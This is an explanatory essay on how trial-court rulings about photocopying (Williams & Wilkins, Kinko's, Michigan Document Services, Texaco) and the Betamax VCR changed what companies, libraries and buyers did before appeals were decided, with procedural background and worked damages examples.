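# How early trial court rulings on new technologies changed industry behavior before appeals were decided

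## What a trial court ruling does before an appeal is decided

When a new technology reaches the market in the United States, a court often has to decide whether it is lawful before Congress has written any rule for it. A *trial court*, usually a district court in the federal system, hears the dispute first. A higher court may reach the opposite result years later. In the dispute over the video cassette recorder, which ran from 1976 to 1984, the appeals court reversed the trial court, and the Supreme Court then reversed the appeals court. Companies, investors, rivals and governments cannot suspend their business while they wait. Their actions during the *interim period*, the time between the first significant trial-level ruling and the appeal decision that settles or replaces it, depend partly on what the trial court ordered and partly on what they expect to happen next.

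### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint. The defendant answers it or asks the judge to dismiss it, and if the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence. Either side may then ask for *summary judgment*, a ruling without a trial. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*), the judge grants it when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter and the law favors the side that asked. Any remaining issues go to trial, and the loser may appeal.

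A civil case can take years to go through trial and appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* (2026) reports a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for civil cases in the year to June 2026, and a median of just over ten months from notice of appeal to decision. A party can then petition the Supreme Court, which accepts 50 to 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year. According to the U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement.

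A plaintiff who cannot wait three years for a trial can ask at the start for a *preliminary injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it while the case continues. The first important ruling may therefore come within weeks of the complaint.

The interim period can last longer than ten months, because a party can normally appeal only from a final decision. If a judge rejects a company's main defense at summary judgment but leaves damages for trial, the company may have to litigate the rest of the case before an appeals court reviews that ruling. Under Rule 54(b), the judge may also revise the ruling at any time before final judgment. The opinion is public in the meantime, and other companies read it.

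Federal law provides two ways to appeal before a final judgment, both in section 1292 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*. A party can appeal at once from an order that grants or refuses an injunction. For other orders it needs permission, and Judge Carnes, writing for a federal appeals court, listed the steps. The trial judge must certify in writing that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for difference of opinion about it, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The party must apply within ten days, and the appeals court is then free to accept or refuse the appeal. Applying does not by itself pause the case in the trial court. Disputes over new technology easily meet the requirement for a difference of opinion, but a clean question of law is harder to find in them because so much depends on what the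 product does and how people use it.

### Whom a decision binds

A trial court's order, unlike its opinion, is directed at particular people. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and attorneys, and others who act in concert with them, if they have actual notice of it. The court can hold violators in contempt.

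The opinion explaining a trial court's order binds almost nobody. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a standard treatise's rule that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent in another district, in the same district, or even on the same judge in a different case. A few judges have taken another view. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) describes an Ohio federal ruling from that year in which the court considered itself bound to follow its own earlier judgments. However, the court in the 1927 case cited by the Ohio court discussed only courtesy between judges, and it declined to follow the earlier decision. A losing defendant's rival is therefore normally under no order, even if it sells the same product in the same district.

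Orders against the federal government used to be a partial exception, because some judges barred the government from applying a policy to anyone. In June 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* limited such injunctions to what the parties need for complete relief. Class actions and some challenges to agency action can still lead to wider relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions from the five months before the decision. A year after the decision, 14 of those injunctions were still in effect nationwide.

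### Stays and bonds

A *stay* suspends a court's order, often until an appeal is decided. The winner generally cannot collect a money judgment for 30 days, and the loser can extend that pause by posting a bond, if it can afford one. An injunction, however, takes effect immediately, even if the defendant appeals, unless the defendant persuades a judge to suspend it.

Courts use a four-part test to decide whether to stay a ruling during an appeal, which the Supreme Court restated in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), an immigration case. They consider whether the applicant has strongly shown that it is likely to win the appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors count most. No applicant has a right to a stay, even one who faces irreparable harm. Because the test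 includes the likely outcome of the appeal, a decision on a stay also gives outsiders an early hint of what the appeals judges think.

The rules also provide some protection for a defendant who obeys a preliminary injunction and later turns out to have been right. Plaintiffs other than the federal government must usually post security, called an *injunction bond*, in an amount the judge thinks proper to cover the costs and damages of a party wrongly restrained. The bond protects only the parties to the case, so a company that withdrew a product because of someone else's injunction has no claim on it.

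### Fair use, secondary liability and statutory damages

Much of the law at issue is copyright law, and three of its concepts recur. *Fair use* permits some copying without the owner's permission. *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* requires courts to consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the user took; and the effect on the work's market or value. Congress attached no weights to the factors, so two careful judges can disagree about the same product. This is one reason a first ruling on a new kind of copying is weak evidence of how the courts will finally decide.

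*Secondary liability* is responsibility for infringement that other people commit, such as the users of a product. One form of it is contributory infringement. Congress never wrote a specific framework for this form, so judges built one, partly by borrowing from patent law, as Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) notes. The Supreme Court narrowed it in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*. A service provider is now liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can show this intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court reasoned that internet access has substantial lawful uses and that the provider had not encouraged the unlawful ones. Companies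 in earlier disputes had no such rule to rely on, so judging their caution by it would be a mistake.

A copyright owner can claim *statutory damages* without proving any actual loss. Under *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, the owner may choose them at any time before final judgment, in place of actual damages and the infringer's profits. The normal range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court may award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. According to legislative notes published by GovInfo, an infringer owes one award for each work, however many times it infringed that work. Sprigman (2022) calls the range wide, and it becomes enormous for a product that involves many works.

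### Five ways a ruling can change conduct

The simplest effect of a trial court ruling is compulsion. A company under an injunction removes a feature or installs a filter because its officers would otherwise be in contempt. This applies only to the people the order binds, and it ends if a court stays the order.

A ruling can also raise *expected liability*, the chance of losing multiplied by the amount at stake, for companies that nobody has sued. It may raise the amount as well as the chance, because a copyright owner can argue that a firm that carried on after a court ruled against a similar product infringed willfully. The firm can respond that it still reasonably believed its use was fair, since the ruling was a single non-binding opinion under appeal, but it has to account for the risk that a court would reject this argument.

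A ruling also gives companies new information about the law. An opinion shows which facts troubled the judge, and a company can use that to *design around* the ruling, changing its product so that the reasoning no longer covers it. A favorable opinion is just as useful, because a company can use it as a template. *Camreta* contains a clear example of an opinion changing behavior without any penalty. An appeals court had held that child protection officials needed a warrant for certain interviews in schools, but excused the officials in the case from paying damages. Oregon revised its legal advice to caseworkers anyway. Because an appeals court's opinions bind the district courts below it, that ruling had more influence than a trial judge's opinion would have.

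A trial court ruling also shifts bargaining power. If a plaintiff claims $50 million and both sides put its chance of winning at 20%, a settlement near $10 million suits them both, leaving legal costs aside. If a ruling raises that chance to 60%, the figure rises to about $30 million. A preliminary injunction can raise the settlement further, since a defendant whose product is off the market loses revenue every month. Settling can also preserve a ruling that might have been reversed on appeal, because an appellant who settles ordinarily gives up the claim to have the lower court's decision vacated, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Camreta*.

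Finally, a ruling can scare off investors. A start-up may need new money well before an appeals court rules, and even investors who think the trial judge was wrong may prefer a company that isn't being sued. A profitable company can fund itself while it waits for the appeal, so two firms with the same product and the same lawyers may respond to one ruling in opposite ways.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm will earn $20 million before the appeal from a feature that uses 10,000 copyrighted works. It thinks it has a 20% chance of losing if the owners sue. Then a trial court elsewhere rules against a similar product, and the firm raises its estimate to 60%. Assume for now that withdrawing the feature would remove the liability. The firm should continue as long as

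earnings > chance of losing × number of works × award per work.

| Award per work | Total if the firm loses | Expected loss at 20% | Expected loss at 60% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | Continues before and after the ruling |
| $5,000 | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million | Continues before, stops after |
| $30,000 | $300 million | $60 million | $180 million | Should have stopped before the ruling |

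The ruling changes the decision only in the middle row. With a 20% chance of losing, the firm breaks even at an award of $10,000 per work, and with a 60% chance, it breaks even at about $3,333. The decision stays the same below that range because the ruling does not raise the expected loss enough, and above it because the expected loss was already high enough before the ruling. The firm does not know in advance where in the legal range a court would set the award, so its guess about the award can matter as much as its guess about who will win.

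The example assumes that stopping removes the liability, which is true for a firm deciding whether to launch. But a firm that has already copied all 10,000 works faces the same number of awards whether it stops or not. Stopping would mainly help it avoid awards for new works, an injunction or a finding of willfulness. The example also ignores that the owners could choose the firm's profits instead of statutory damages. They might well do so in the $750 row, but even if they could recover the whole $20 million, a 60% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $12 million, and the firm would still continue.

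The possibility of bankruptcy gives a company more reason to continue operating, because it limits what the company can lose. A company with $5 million in other assets and $20 million in earnings can lose at most $25 million, so at $5,000 a work its expected loss after the ruling is $15 million rather than $30 million. Executives and investors whom the owners might sue individually have more reason to stop, because they cannot leave a personal debt behind in a failed company. Continuing may also be worth more than the $20 million, since users who join during the interim period may stay for years, and a product with millions of users is harder for a court or a legislature to remove.

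### Conduct that follows a ruling

A change that follows a ruling may have other causes. The company may have already planned it because the old product was losing money or a better one was ready. The filing of the lawsuit may have led the company to decide on the change months before the judge ruled. Another court may have ruled, or Congress may have begun to legislate, around the same time. Sometimes the ruling and the change have the same cause. For example, evidence that customers use a service mostly for infringement can persuade a judge to rule against the service and a partner to abandon it, and the partner might have left without the ruling.

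Researchers can also underestimate a ruling's effect. If companies expect the ruling and adjust early, little changes on the day it is issued. There are few records of products that nobody built or start-ups that nobody funded. Most cases settle or end early, so the disputes that produce rulings are an unrepresentative sample.

Two statistical methods can help estimate a ruling's effect. An *event study* tests whether share prices moved unusually when news such as a ruling came out. It measures only the effect of what investors hadn't expected. If they already thought an adverse ruling 80% likely, most of the fall came earlier, and the price change on the day reflects the remaining 20%. A *difference-in-differences* comparison compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. If investment rose 12% in the affected industry and 9% in the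 other, the estimated effect is three percentage points, provided investment in both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Where neither method is possible, the better evidence is usually a document from the time, such as a board minute or a licensing offer, in which a company gives the ruling as its reason for acting. Even that needs care, because managers may cite a ruling to justify a decision they wanted to make anyway.

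## Photocopying in libraries, copy shops and company laboratories, 1968–1996

Minutes and annual reports from the National Library of Medicine, a US government library in Maryland, show how one defendant behaved after a trial-level finding went against it and before a later decision replaced that finding. The library and a smaller one for staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) copied journal articles for researchers. Williams & Wilkins, a Baltimore publisher of 37 medical journals, sued the government over the copying in February 1968.

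### Two cents a page

In 1935, an association of book publishers and a committee representing libraries agreed that a library could make a scholar a single photographic copy of part of a work instead of lending it. The agreement had no legal force, but Weinberg (1975), in *The Photocopying Revolution and the Copyright Crisis*, thought it had probably guided most large libraries ever since. Cheap machines then greatly increased the amount of copying. Weinberg cites estimates of 3.6 billion photocopies made in the United States in 1962 and 27.5 billion in 1967.

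From 1957, the National Library of Medicine sent other libraries free photocopies of articles instead of lending them the journals. It filled about 120,000 such requests in 1968, according to the U.S. Court of Claims decision in *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), and the NIH library filled 85,744 in 1970. Both libraries normally made one copy of one article per request and turned down requests for more than about 50 pages.

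According to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM in '68*, Williams & Wilkins was willing, before it sued, to let the copying continue within the library's limits for a royalty of two cents a page. The two sides made no deal. Time magazine reported that the two libraries copied 2.2 million pages from all sources in 1970, so even if every publisher had charged this rate, the bill would have been $44,000 a year. The National Library of Medicine alone had an annual appropriation of about $24 million by 1972. Its director, Martin Cummings, was more concerned about the precedent. His library could probably afford two cents a page, but smaller ones could not, and the publisher might later ask for five or ten.

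### A finding without an order

The case went to the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government. A trial commissioner, James F. Davis, took the evidence and recommended a decision, which the court's seven judges could adopt or reject. On February 16, 1972, he recommended judgment for the publisher, concluding that both libraries had infringed its copyrights and that their copying reduced its potential market.

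Davis's report was not binding. Cummings told his governing board in March that it was only a recommendation and that academics had greatly misunderstood it, according to the minutes in the National Library of Medicine's *Agenda, Forty-First Meeting of the Board of Regents* (1972).

Even a final judgment could not have stopped the copying, because the publisher sued under section 1498(b) of Title 28, which made the United States liable for damages for copyright infringement but did not let a court enjoin it. At worst, the government would have had to pay for past copying and any that continued. Private libraries faced a greater risk because copyright owners could seek injunctions against universities and hospitals, and could cite the full court's opinion if it adopted Davis's reasoning.

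The government therefore objected to the report and continued photocopying. *The Early Years*, the National Library of Medicine's annual report for the year to June 1972, states that the library kept supplying photocopies on the advice of the Department of Justice, and describes this as continuing a thirty-year policy.

### The 21 months before the reversal

The publisher changed its conduct more than the libraries did. By late March 1972, it was offering medical libraries immunity if they paid two and a half to three times the normal subscription price. The National Library of Medicine's *Programs and Services, Fiscal Year 1973* describes a general plan that the publisher also drew up. Institutions would pay a higher subscription rate that included a license to make unlimited single copies of articles, and libraries would pay a further five cents a page for interlibrary loan copies. That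 fee was two and a half times the royalty the publisher had first requested. The timing suggests that the publisher thought Davis's report had strengthened its bargaining position.

The libraries refused together. Bernice Hetzner, a librarian on the National Library of Medicine's board, reported in March that the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries and the Medical Library Association had written to all their members, telling them to accept no proposal from Williams & Wilkins. A library acting alone might have preferred buying a license to risking a lawsuit, but each license sold would have made it harder for the others to argue that copying was free.

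Cummings told his board that the higher prices would cost medical libraries $20 million if all of them agreed to pay, and that similar demands from all publishers would cost academic and public libraries more than $500 million. The library's annual report, however, estimated that the practice could cost several million dollars a year if every publisher adopted it. None of these estimates is good evidence of what licensing would have cost.

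Other journals publicly sided with the libraries. In May 1972, the *Journal of Medical Education* changed its masthead to permit photocopying for noncommercial scientific or educational purposes. In June, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reminded readers that scientists could keep copying single articles from the association's publications. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reaffirmed that nonprofit institutions could copy its articles at will. Professional societies owned these journals and had more reason than a commercial publisher to value wide readership over copying fees. The journals' statements undercut any claim that medical publishing as a whole needed the royalty.

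The National Library of Medicine refused to renew its Williams & Wilkins subscriptions on the new terms. It would pay the higher institutional rate, but not as a license fee or royalty. On October 2, 1972, the publisher gave way in an open letter that kept the higher rates but declared that they had "no connection whatever with a license to photocopy." The letter also withdrew the five-cent fee until the court had heard the case. The publisher got more money without the library admitting that it owed the money for copying. If the library had bought a license, the publisher could have argued to the judges that even the defendant treated copying as requiring payment.

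The library's circulation figures show no retreat from copying:

| Year to June | Requests received | Photocopies sent on interlibrary loan | Requests not filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 219,229 | 93,746 | 39,839 |
| 1971 | 218,982 | 95,559 | 32,838 |
| 1972 | 241,824 | 110,081 | 48,815 |
| 1973 | 256,715 | 114,228 | 62,374 |

Photocopy loans rose 15% in the year of Davis's report and about 4% in the following year. Demand was still growing, and the library attributed the larger number of unfilled requests to staff turnover and a lack of extra workers, so the slowdown may not have reflected caution about the lawsuit. Demand also grew for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. MEDLINE, the library's new computer search service, helped researchers find articles, and rising prices had led some hospital libraries to cancel journals and borrow instead.

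Even so, the library's managers took the risk seriously. Cummings told his board in March 1973 that the court might rule against the library, though he expected a narrow decision that would not endanger all libraries. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Agenda, Forty-Fourth Meeting of the Board of Regents* (1973), he and his deputy had given the highest priority to finding new ways to provide interlibrary loans. Such planning is easy to miss because the library did not need a substitute once it won.

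Both sides also turned to Congress. Library and scientific groups urged it to settle the question in early 1973, and publishers sought a compulsory license, which would let libraries photocopy without permission for a fee. The legislative campaign had begun before Davis's report, however, and the House had passed a copyright revision bill in 1967.

Davis's report probably prompted the license offers, which came within weeks and depended on the idea that copying required permission. Its role in the higher subscription prices is less clear. Weinberg attributed publishers' demand for royalties to a rapid decline in their finances, as public funding fell and costs rose, so Williams & Wilkins might have raised its prices in 1972 even if Davis had ruled against it.

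### The reversal and the tied vote

On November 27, 1973, the Court of Claims rejected Davis's recommendation by four votes to three. The majority held that the copying was fair use, mainly because the publisher had not proved substantial harm, medical research would suffer if the copying stopped, and the problem was for Congress to solve.

The evidence did little to support the publisher's claim of harm. Subscriptions to the four journals in the case had grown substantially between 1958 and 1969. The company's taxable income rose from $272,000 in 1959 to $726,000 in 1966, then fell to $451,000 in 1968. The company had never studied the effect of photocopying on its business, and its chairman relied on what he called general business common sense. The majority thought many researchers who could not get photocopies would take notes, wait for the library's copy or go without the article.

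Davis had counted possible royalties as part of the publisher's market. The majority refused, because a publisher loses a royalty only if it had a right to charge one, and whether it had that right was the question before the court. This objection later became known as the circularity argument.

The difference between public and private libraries also influenced the majority. The court could not enjoin the government, but the judges noted that a finding of infringement would let publishers seek injunctions against every nongovernmental library. The court also could not order the publisher to grant licenses at a reasonable rate. Faced with a choice between permitting the copying and declaring it unlawful, the majority permitted it and called the result a "holding operation" until Congress acted. The majority limited its opinion to the practices of these two libraries.

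The director of the American Library Association called the decision historic in a statement published in the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Librarians Win Williams & Wilkins Reversal*. The ruling also raised doubts about other payments at the National Library of Medicine, where two days later a former deputy director questioned whether it was wise to pay royalties for the commercial files in the library's toxicology database. Cummings replied that paying a company for organizing information into a computer file was different from paying for a single photocopy.

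Williams & Wilkins took the case to the Supreme Court, with financial support from other journal publishers. Justice Blackmun did not take part, and on February 25, 1975, the other eight justices split four to four. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place without setting a precedent, so after seven years of litigation there was still no national rule. Congress set one in the Copyright Act of 1976, which wrote fair use into the statute and gave libraries a separate right to make certain copies. Section 108 allowed interlibrary copying, but not in quantities large enough to replace a subscription.

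Publishers also built the licensing system that the Court of Claims had doubted could work without legislation. The Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit, opened in 1978 to collect photocopying fees for many publishers. A company could pay the Center instead of writing to each journal, which made permission much easier to obtain and weakened the argument that licensing was impractical.

### Kinko's and the course packs

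In the 1980s, professors often gave a copy shop a list of readings, and the shop sold students bound photocopies called *course packs*. Kinko's, a national chain, sought this business. Eight publishers sued it over twelve excerpts in five packs from two New York stores. Kinko's relied partly on the 1976 Copyright Act, which mentions multiple copies for classroom use among the purposes that can qualify as fair use.

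Judge Constance Baker Motley ruled for the publishers in *Basic Books v. Kinko's Graphics Corp.* in March 1991. She found that Kinko's had copied excerpts from their books for profit, although students would use the copies for education, and that its sales competed with the publishers' sales of books and permissions. She also found the infringement willful, despite Kinko's argument that the law was unsettled. She awarded $510,000 in statutory damages, an average of $42,500 per excerpt, and barred Kinko's from copying the plaintiffs' works without permission.

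Unlike Davis's report, this decision included an injunction, backed by the threat of contempt. Kinko's did not appeal. In October 1991, it settled for about $1.9 million, including the publishers' legal costs, and began to seek permission for its course packs. The injunction covered only the eight plaintiffs' works. Kinko's sought permission for other works because of the risk of further lawsuits, which it could now easily estimate. At the average award per excerpt in its own case, a pack with ten unlicensed excerpts could cost it $425,000.

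Many other copy shops began to seek permissions, although they were under no order and Judge Motley's opinion bound no other court. A shop could pass the fees on to students, who had to buy whatever the professor assigned, so compliance cost it little as long as its competitors also paid. The Copyright Clearance Center began licensing course packs in 1991, which gave the shops a more practical way to comply. The timing makes *Kinko's* a likely cause of the change, although the publishers' willingness to sue other shops probably mattered as much as her reasoning.

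Kinko's settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The rule for course packs remained one trial judge's opinion until a smaller company challenged it in another part of the country.

### Why Michigan Document Services refused

James Smith owned Michigan Document Services, a copy shop in Ann Arbor that served students at the University of Michigan. After the *Kinko's* ruling, he consulted a lawyer, who told him that copying without permission was risky but that the ruling had flaws. Smith went to a law library to read about fair use and concluded that Judge Motley was wrong. He said so in speeches and articles, and he advertised that professors who used his shop would not have to wait for publishers' permission.

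Smith's refusal made both legal and commercial sense to him. When most shops pay fees and wait for permission, a shop that does neither can charge less and work faster. The advantage of ignoring a non-binding ruling therefore grows as more competitors follow it, at least until someone sues.

Three publishers sued over six excerpts, each 5% to 30% of the original work. In 1994, a federal trial judge granted them summary judgment, found Smith's infringement willful and awarded $5,000 per work. In February 1996, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, reversed by two votes to one and held that the copying was fair use. The court then agreed to rehear the case before all its active judges, which set aside the panel's decision. In November 1996, they ruled for the publishers by eight votes to five.

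The majority in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* agreed with Judge Motley that the relevant use was the shop's commercial one. The judges also gave weight to the market for permissions. Other shops were already paying publishers for course packs, and widespread free copying would destroy that income. Some of those shops had changed their practices after *Kinko's*, and five years later their payments helped to show that Smith's copying caused harm.

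However, the majority threw out the finding of willfulness and sent the question of damages back to the trial judge. They called fair use one of the most unsettled areas of law and cited the panel's decision and the dissents as evidence that reasonable people could disagree. Smith had known about *Kinko's* and publicly disagreed with it. Although he lost, the majority concluded that his belief that his copying was fair use had not been unreasonable.

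In the Sixth Circuit, a company's infringement was not willful merely because it acted on a view of the law that a single trial court elsewhere had rejected in a case against a rival. Smith still had to pay ordinary damages, and it took four years of litigation for him to learn that his belief had been reasonable. Kinko's had made a similar argument about unsettled law in 1991 and failed, so a cautious shop owner could not have relied on that argument.

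### Texaco and the market for licenses

Company laboratories had a weaker claim to public benefit than the NIH, but they copied articles in much the same way. In 1985, the American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company Texaco. Texaco employed several hundred scientists, so the two sides agreed to examine one of them, chosen at random, and to try the fair use question first. The scientist chosen, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering, had photocopies of eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* in his files and had kept most of them for future reference.

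Judge Pierre Leval ruled in July 1992 that Texaco's copying was not fair use. The copying served research, but the research served a commercial business, and Chickering's copies merely saved the company from buying extra subscriptions. Judge Leval also relied on the existence of the Copyright Clearance Center. In 1973, the Court of Claims had doubted that any workable licensing system existed, but by 1992 companies could easily buy permission through the Center, and many did.

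The ruling decided only the fair use defense, so Texaco faced no immediate injunction or damages award. Judge Leval certified an early appeal under section 1292(b), and the Second Circuit appeals court affirmed his decision 2–1 in October 1994. That was 27 months after his ruling, while the copy shops waited more than five years after *Kinko's* for an appellate decision. Texaco asked the Supreme Court to hear the case but settled in May 1995. Without admitting wrongdoing, it paid more than $1 million and agreed to take licenses from the Copyright Clearance Center for five years.

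Judge Leval's ruling alone does not explain that result. Texaco settled only after losing the appeal, and many other companies had bought licenses before he ruled. They did so in response to the 1976 act, the lower cost of obtaining permission and the publishers' lawsuits.

### The circularity argument

Texaco argued that the publishers' claim of lost license fees was circular, because Texaco needed a license only if its copying was not fair use. Judge Jacobs, who dissented in the Second Circuit, added that a licensing market would not fully develop unless courts rejected the fair use defense, yet courts were being asked to reject the defense because of harm to that market.

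Law professor James Gibson described how the problem can grow in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). Because the limits of fair use are unclear and the penalties for a mistake are severe, careful users buy licenses even when they probably do not need them. Courts then see an established market and treat unlicensed use as harmful to it. As a result, more uses legally require permission, and later users become cautious about uses slightly beyond those. Gibson called this process *doctrinal feedback*, and it can occur without a change in the statute or bad faith.

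Buying a license can save a company money even when it has a strong fair use case. Suppose the company has a 90% chance of winning but would lose $100,000 if it failed. Its expected loss is $10,000 before legal fees, so a $2,000 annual license costs less. If a hundred companies in the same position all buy one, a court will see $200,000 in annual revenue and no one copying for free. The court cannot tell from the payments alone that every buyer thought it would probably win.

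An early trial court ruling can start this process or speed it up. If the ruling lowers a company's estimated chance of winning from 90% to 60%, its expected loss rises to $40,000, and companies will pay much more for a license. They keep paying while the law is unsettled, and by the time an appeals court considers the question, the licensing market is larger than it was at trial. A reversal might not undo this, because companies may have signed multi-year contracts or may prefer a small fee to another dispute.

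The Second Circuit majority in *Texaco* replied that counting lost fees would be circular only if the possibility of payment settled the case by itself. It said judges should count lost fees only from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed," and should weigh them with the other factors. The Sixth Circuit majority replied that the circularity objection would also let a company that reprinted entire books claim it had caused no harm, because a publisher's right to revenue from selling whole books also depends on copyright law.

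The Sixth Circuit's reply shows that courts cannot ignore income just because it depends on a legal right, but not that an existing license market is good evidence of what the law should require. Buyers who think they need permission make the same payments as buyers who only want to avoid a lawsuit. The test of a "traditional" or "reasonable" market does not distinguish between these buyers either, since a market that began because buyers wanted to avoid lawsuits can become traditional.

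Other decisions have limited the effect of licensing evidence. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court said that asking for permission does not count against a fair use defense, because the user may want to avoid litigation. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the Second Circuit held that a publisher's payments for some images did not make its unlicensed use of others unfair when that use served a different purpose. These limits help most when a new use changes the purpose of the original, so they would have done little for Chickering, who copied articles to read them. The same dispute has since arisen over AI licensing deals.

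A cautious company that takes a license while the law is unsettled can also state in the contract that it does not concede that it needs one. The National Library of Medicine did something similar in 1972, when it paid Williams & Wilkins a higher price on the written understanding that the money did not buy permission to copy. The company's payment would still count in the market figures, but the statement would show a later court why the company paid.

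## The video cassette recorder, 1976–1984

In the photocopying cases, publishers sued the libraries, shops and companies that made the copies. Sony only sold the Betamax, a machine people used to record television programs at home, but two film studios argued that this made it responsible for what its customers recorded. The dispute had two interim periods. In the first, from October 1979 to October 1981, Sony had won at trial and the studios were appealing. In the second, from October 1981 to January 1984, Sony had lost in the appeals court and was waiting for the Supreme Court to rule.

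### Sony wins at trial

Sony began selling the Betamax in November 1975. Universal and Disney sued a year later, three weeks after Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1976. They named as defendants Sony, its American distributor, its advertising agency, four retailers and one Betamax owner, William Griffiths. *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31* (Litman, 2015) reports that Griffiths was a client of Universal's law firm and had agreed to be sued. The studio wanted no money from him. Its lawyers thought they needed a home user in the case because their claim against Sony depended on showing that Sony's customers infringed.

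Universal may also have had a commercial motive. Its parent company, MCA, was preparing to test its own videodisc system in 1977, and the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case* suggests that Universal wanted to keep the Betamax from taking the home video market first.

In October 1979, after three years of litigation and a five-week trial, the federal district court in Los Angeles rejected all the studios' claims in *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of America*. The court described its task as balancing public access to programs against the reward authors need to produce them. The judge concluded that Congress had never meant to give copyright owners control over home recording. When Congress first protected sound recordings in 1971, the House committee wrote that it did not intend to restrain people from taping music at home, and the judge applied the same reasoning to video.

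He also held that home recording was fair use and that, even if it were not, Sony would not be liable. He considered the recorder a *staple article of commerce*, a patent law term for a product with ordinary lawful uses, whose seller is not liable when buyers misuse it. He added that he would have refused an injunction even if Sony had been liable.

The trial court's ruling lowered Sony's legal risk but did not change what Sony was allowed to do, since no order had stopped it from selling recorders before the trial. The lawsuit had not visibly discouraged buyers either, as US sales of all brands rose from about 30,000 in 1976 to about 170,000 in 1977.

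### Sony loses on appeal, but no order follows

On October 19, 1981, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reversed almost all of the decision. Judge Kilkenny reasoned in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Sony Corp. of America* (1981) that the 1976 act gave copyright owners broad rights, limited only by the exceptions Congress had listed, which did not include home video recording. The court also rejected fair use, because people who taped a program used it for the same purpose as the original broadcast. It held the manufacturer, the distributor, the retailers and the advertising agency liable for their customers' infringement.

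The court sent the question of a remedy back to the trial judge and suggested that he might require a continuing royalty. It did not itself order anyone to stop selling recorders or to pay damages. The judge had still not decided when the Supreme Court heard the case fifteen months later. Like the trial commissioner's 1972 report against the National Library of Medicine, the ruling declared the conduct unlawful without stopping it.

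The possible liability was nevertheless huge. At oral argument in January 1983, Sony's lawyer, Dean Dunlavey, told the Supreme Court that the studios were seeking an injunction, statutory damages of $250 per owner per program, or both (*Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, 1983). He said there were more than five million owners. If each had copied one of the studios' programs, the damages would have been more than $1.25 billion. The studios counted each owner as a separate infringer, so under their theory the rule of one award per work would not have limited this sum.

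Universal also used the ruling against Sony's rivals, filing a second suit against about 50 other suppliers of recorders. It filed another against Sony that covered everything Universal had ever put on television. The other suppliers were in a worse position than Michigan Document Services, the copy shop that ignored a New York trial judge's opinion, because the Ninth Circuit's opinion bound the trial courts in its region. A supplier sued there had little hope of winning unless the Supreme Court or Congress stepped in.

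### What makers and buyers did

Recorder makers kept selling after Sony's loss, and sales grew about as fast as they had after its win. The table combines several trade counts. The figures for 1976 and 1981 come from the Museum of Broadcast Communications, and the forecast for 1980 from TV Digest (1980), a trade newsletter.

| Year | US recorder sales | State of the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 30,000 | Studios sue in November |
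| 1977 | 170,000 | Awaiting trial |
| 1980 | 550,000 (forecast) | Sony has won at trial; studios appeal |
| 1981 | 1.4 million | Sony loses on appeal in October |
| 1982 | 2.03 million | Supreme Court agrees in June to hear the case |
| 1983 | 4.08 million (estimate) | Supreme Court hears argument in January and October |
| 1984 | 6 million (forecast) | Supreme Court rules for Sony on January 17 |

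TV Digest made its forecast three months after the trial ruling, so sales in 1979 were probably no higher than 550,000. If so, they grew at least two and a half times in the two years after Sony won at trial. They almost tripled in the two years after it lost on appeal.

Growth slowed to about 45% in 1982. The ruling may have contributed, but the country was also in a recession. RCA, which sold both recorders and videodisc players, told dealers that August that sales of video products were ahead of the previous year despite the recession. Sales then doubled in 1983, while the ruling against Sony still stood. The 1984 forecast was made in the first days of January, before the Supreme Court decided the case, so the trade expected rapid growth to continue whether or not Sony won.

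Videodisc players offer a rough comparison. They could not record, so the 1981 ruling did not apply to them. A buyer worried about the future of recorders could have bought a player instead, but few did. Player sales rose by about a third in 1983, to some 300,000, while recorder sales doubled. The comparison can't show how many more recorders people would have bought without the ruling, because a machine that could not record was much less useful. It does suggest that the ruling did not drive buyers away in large numbers.

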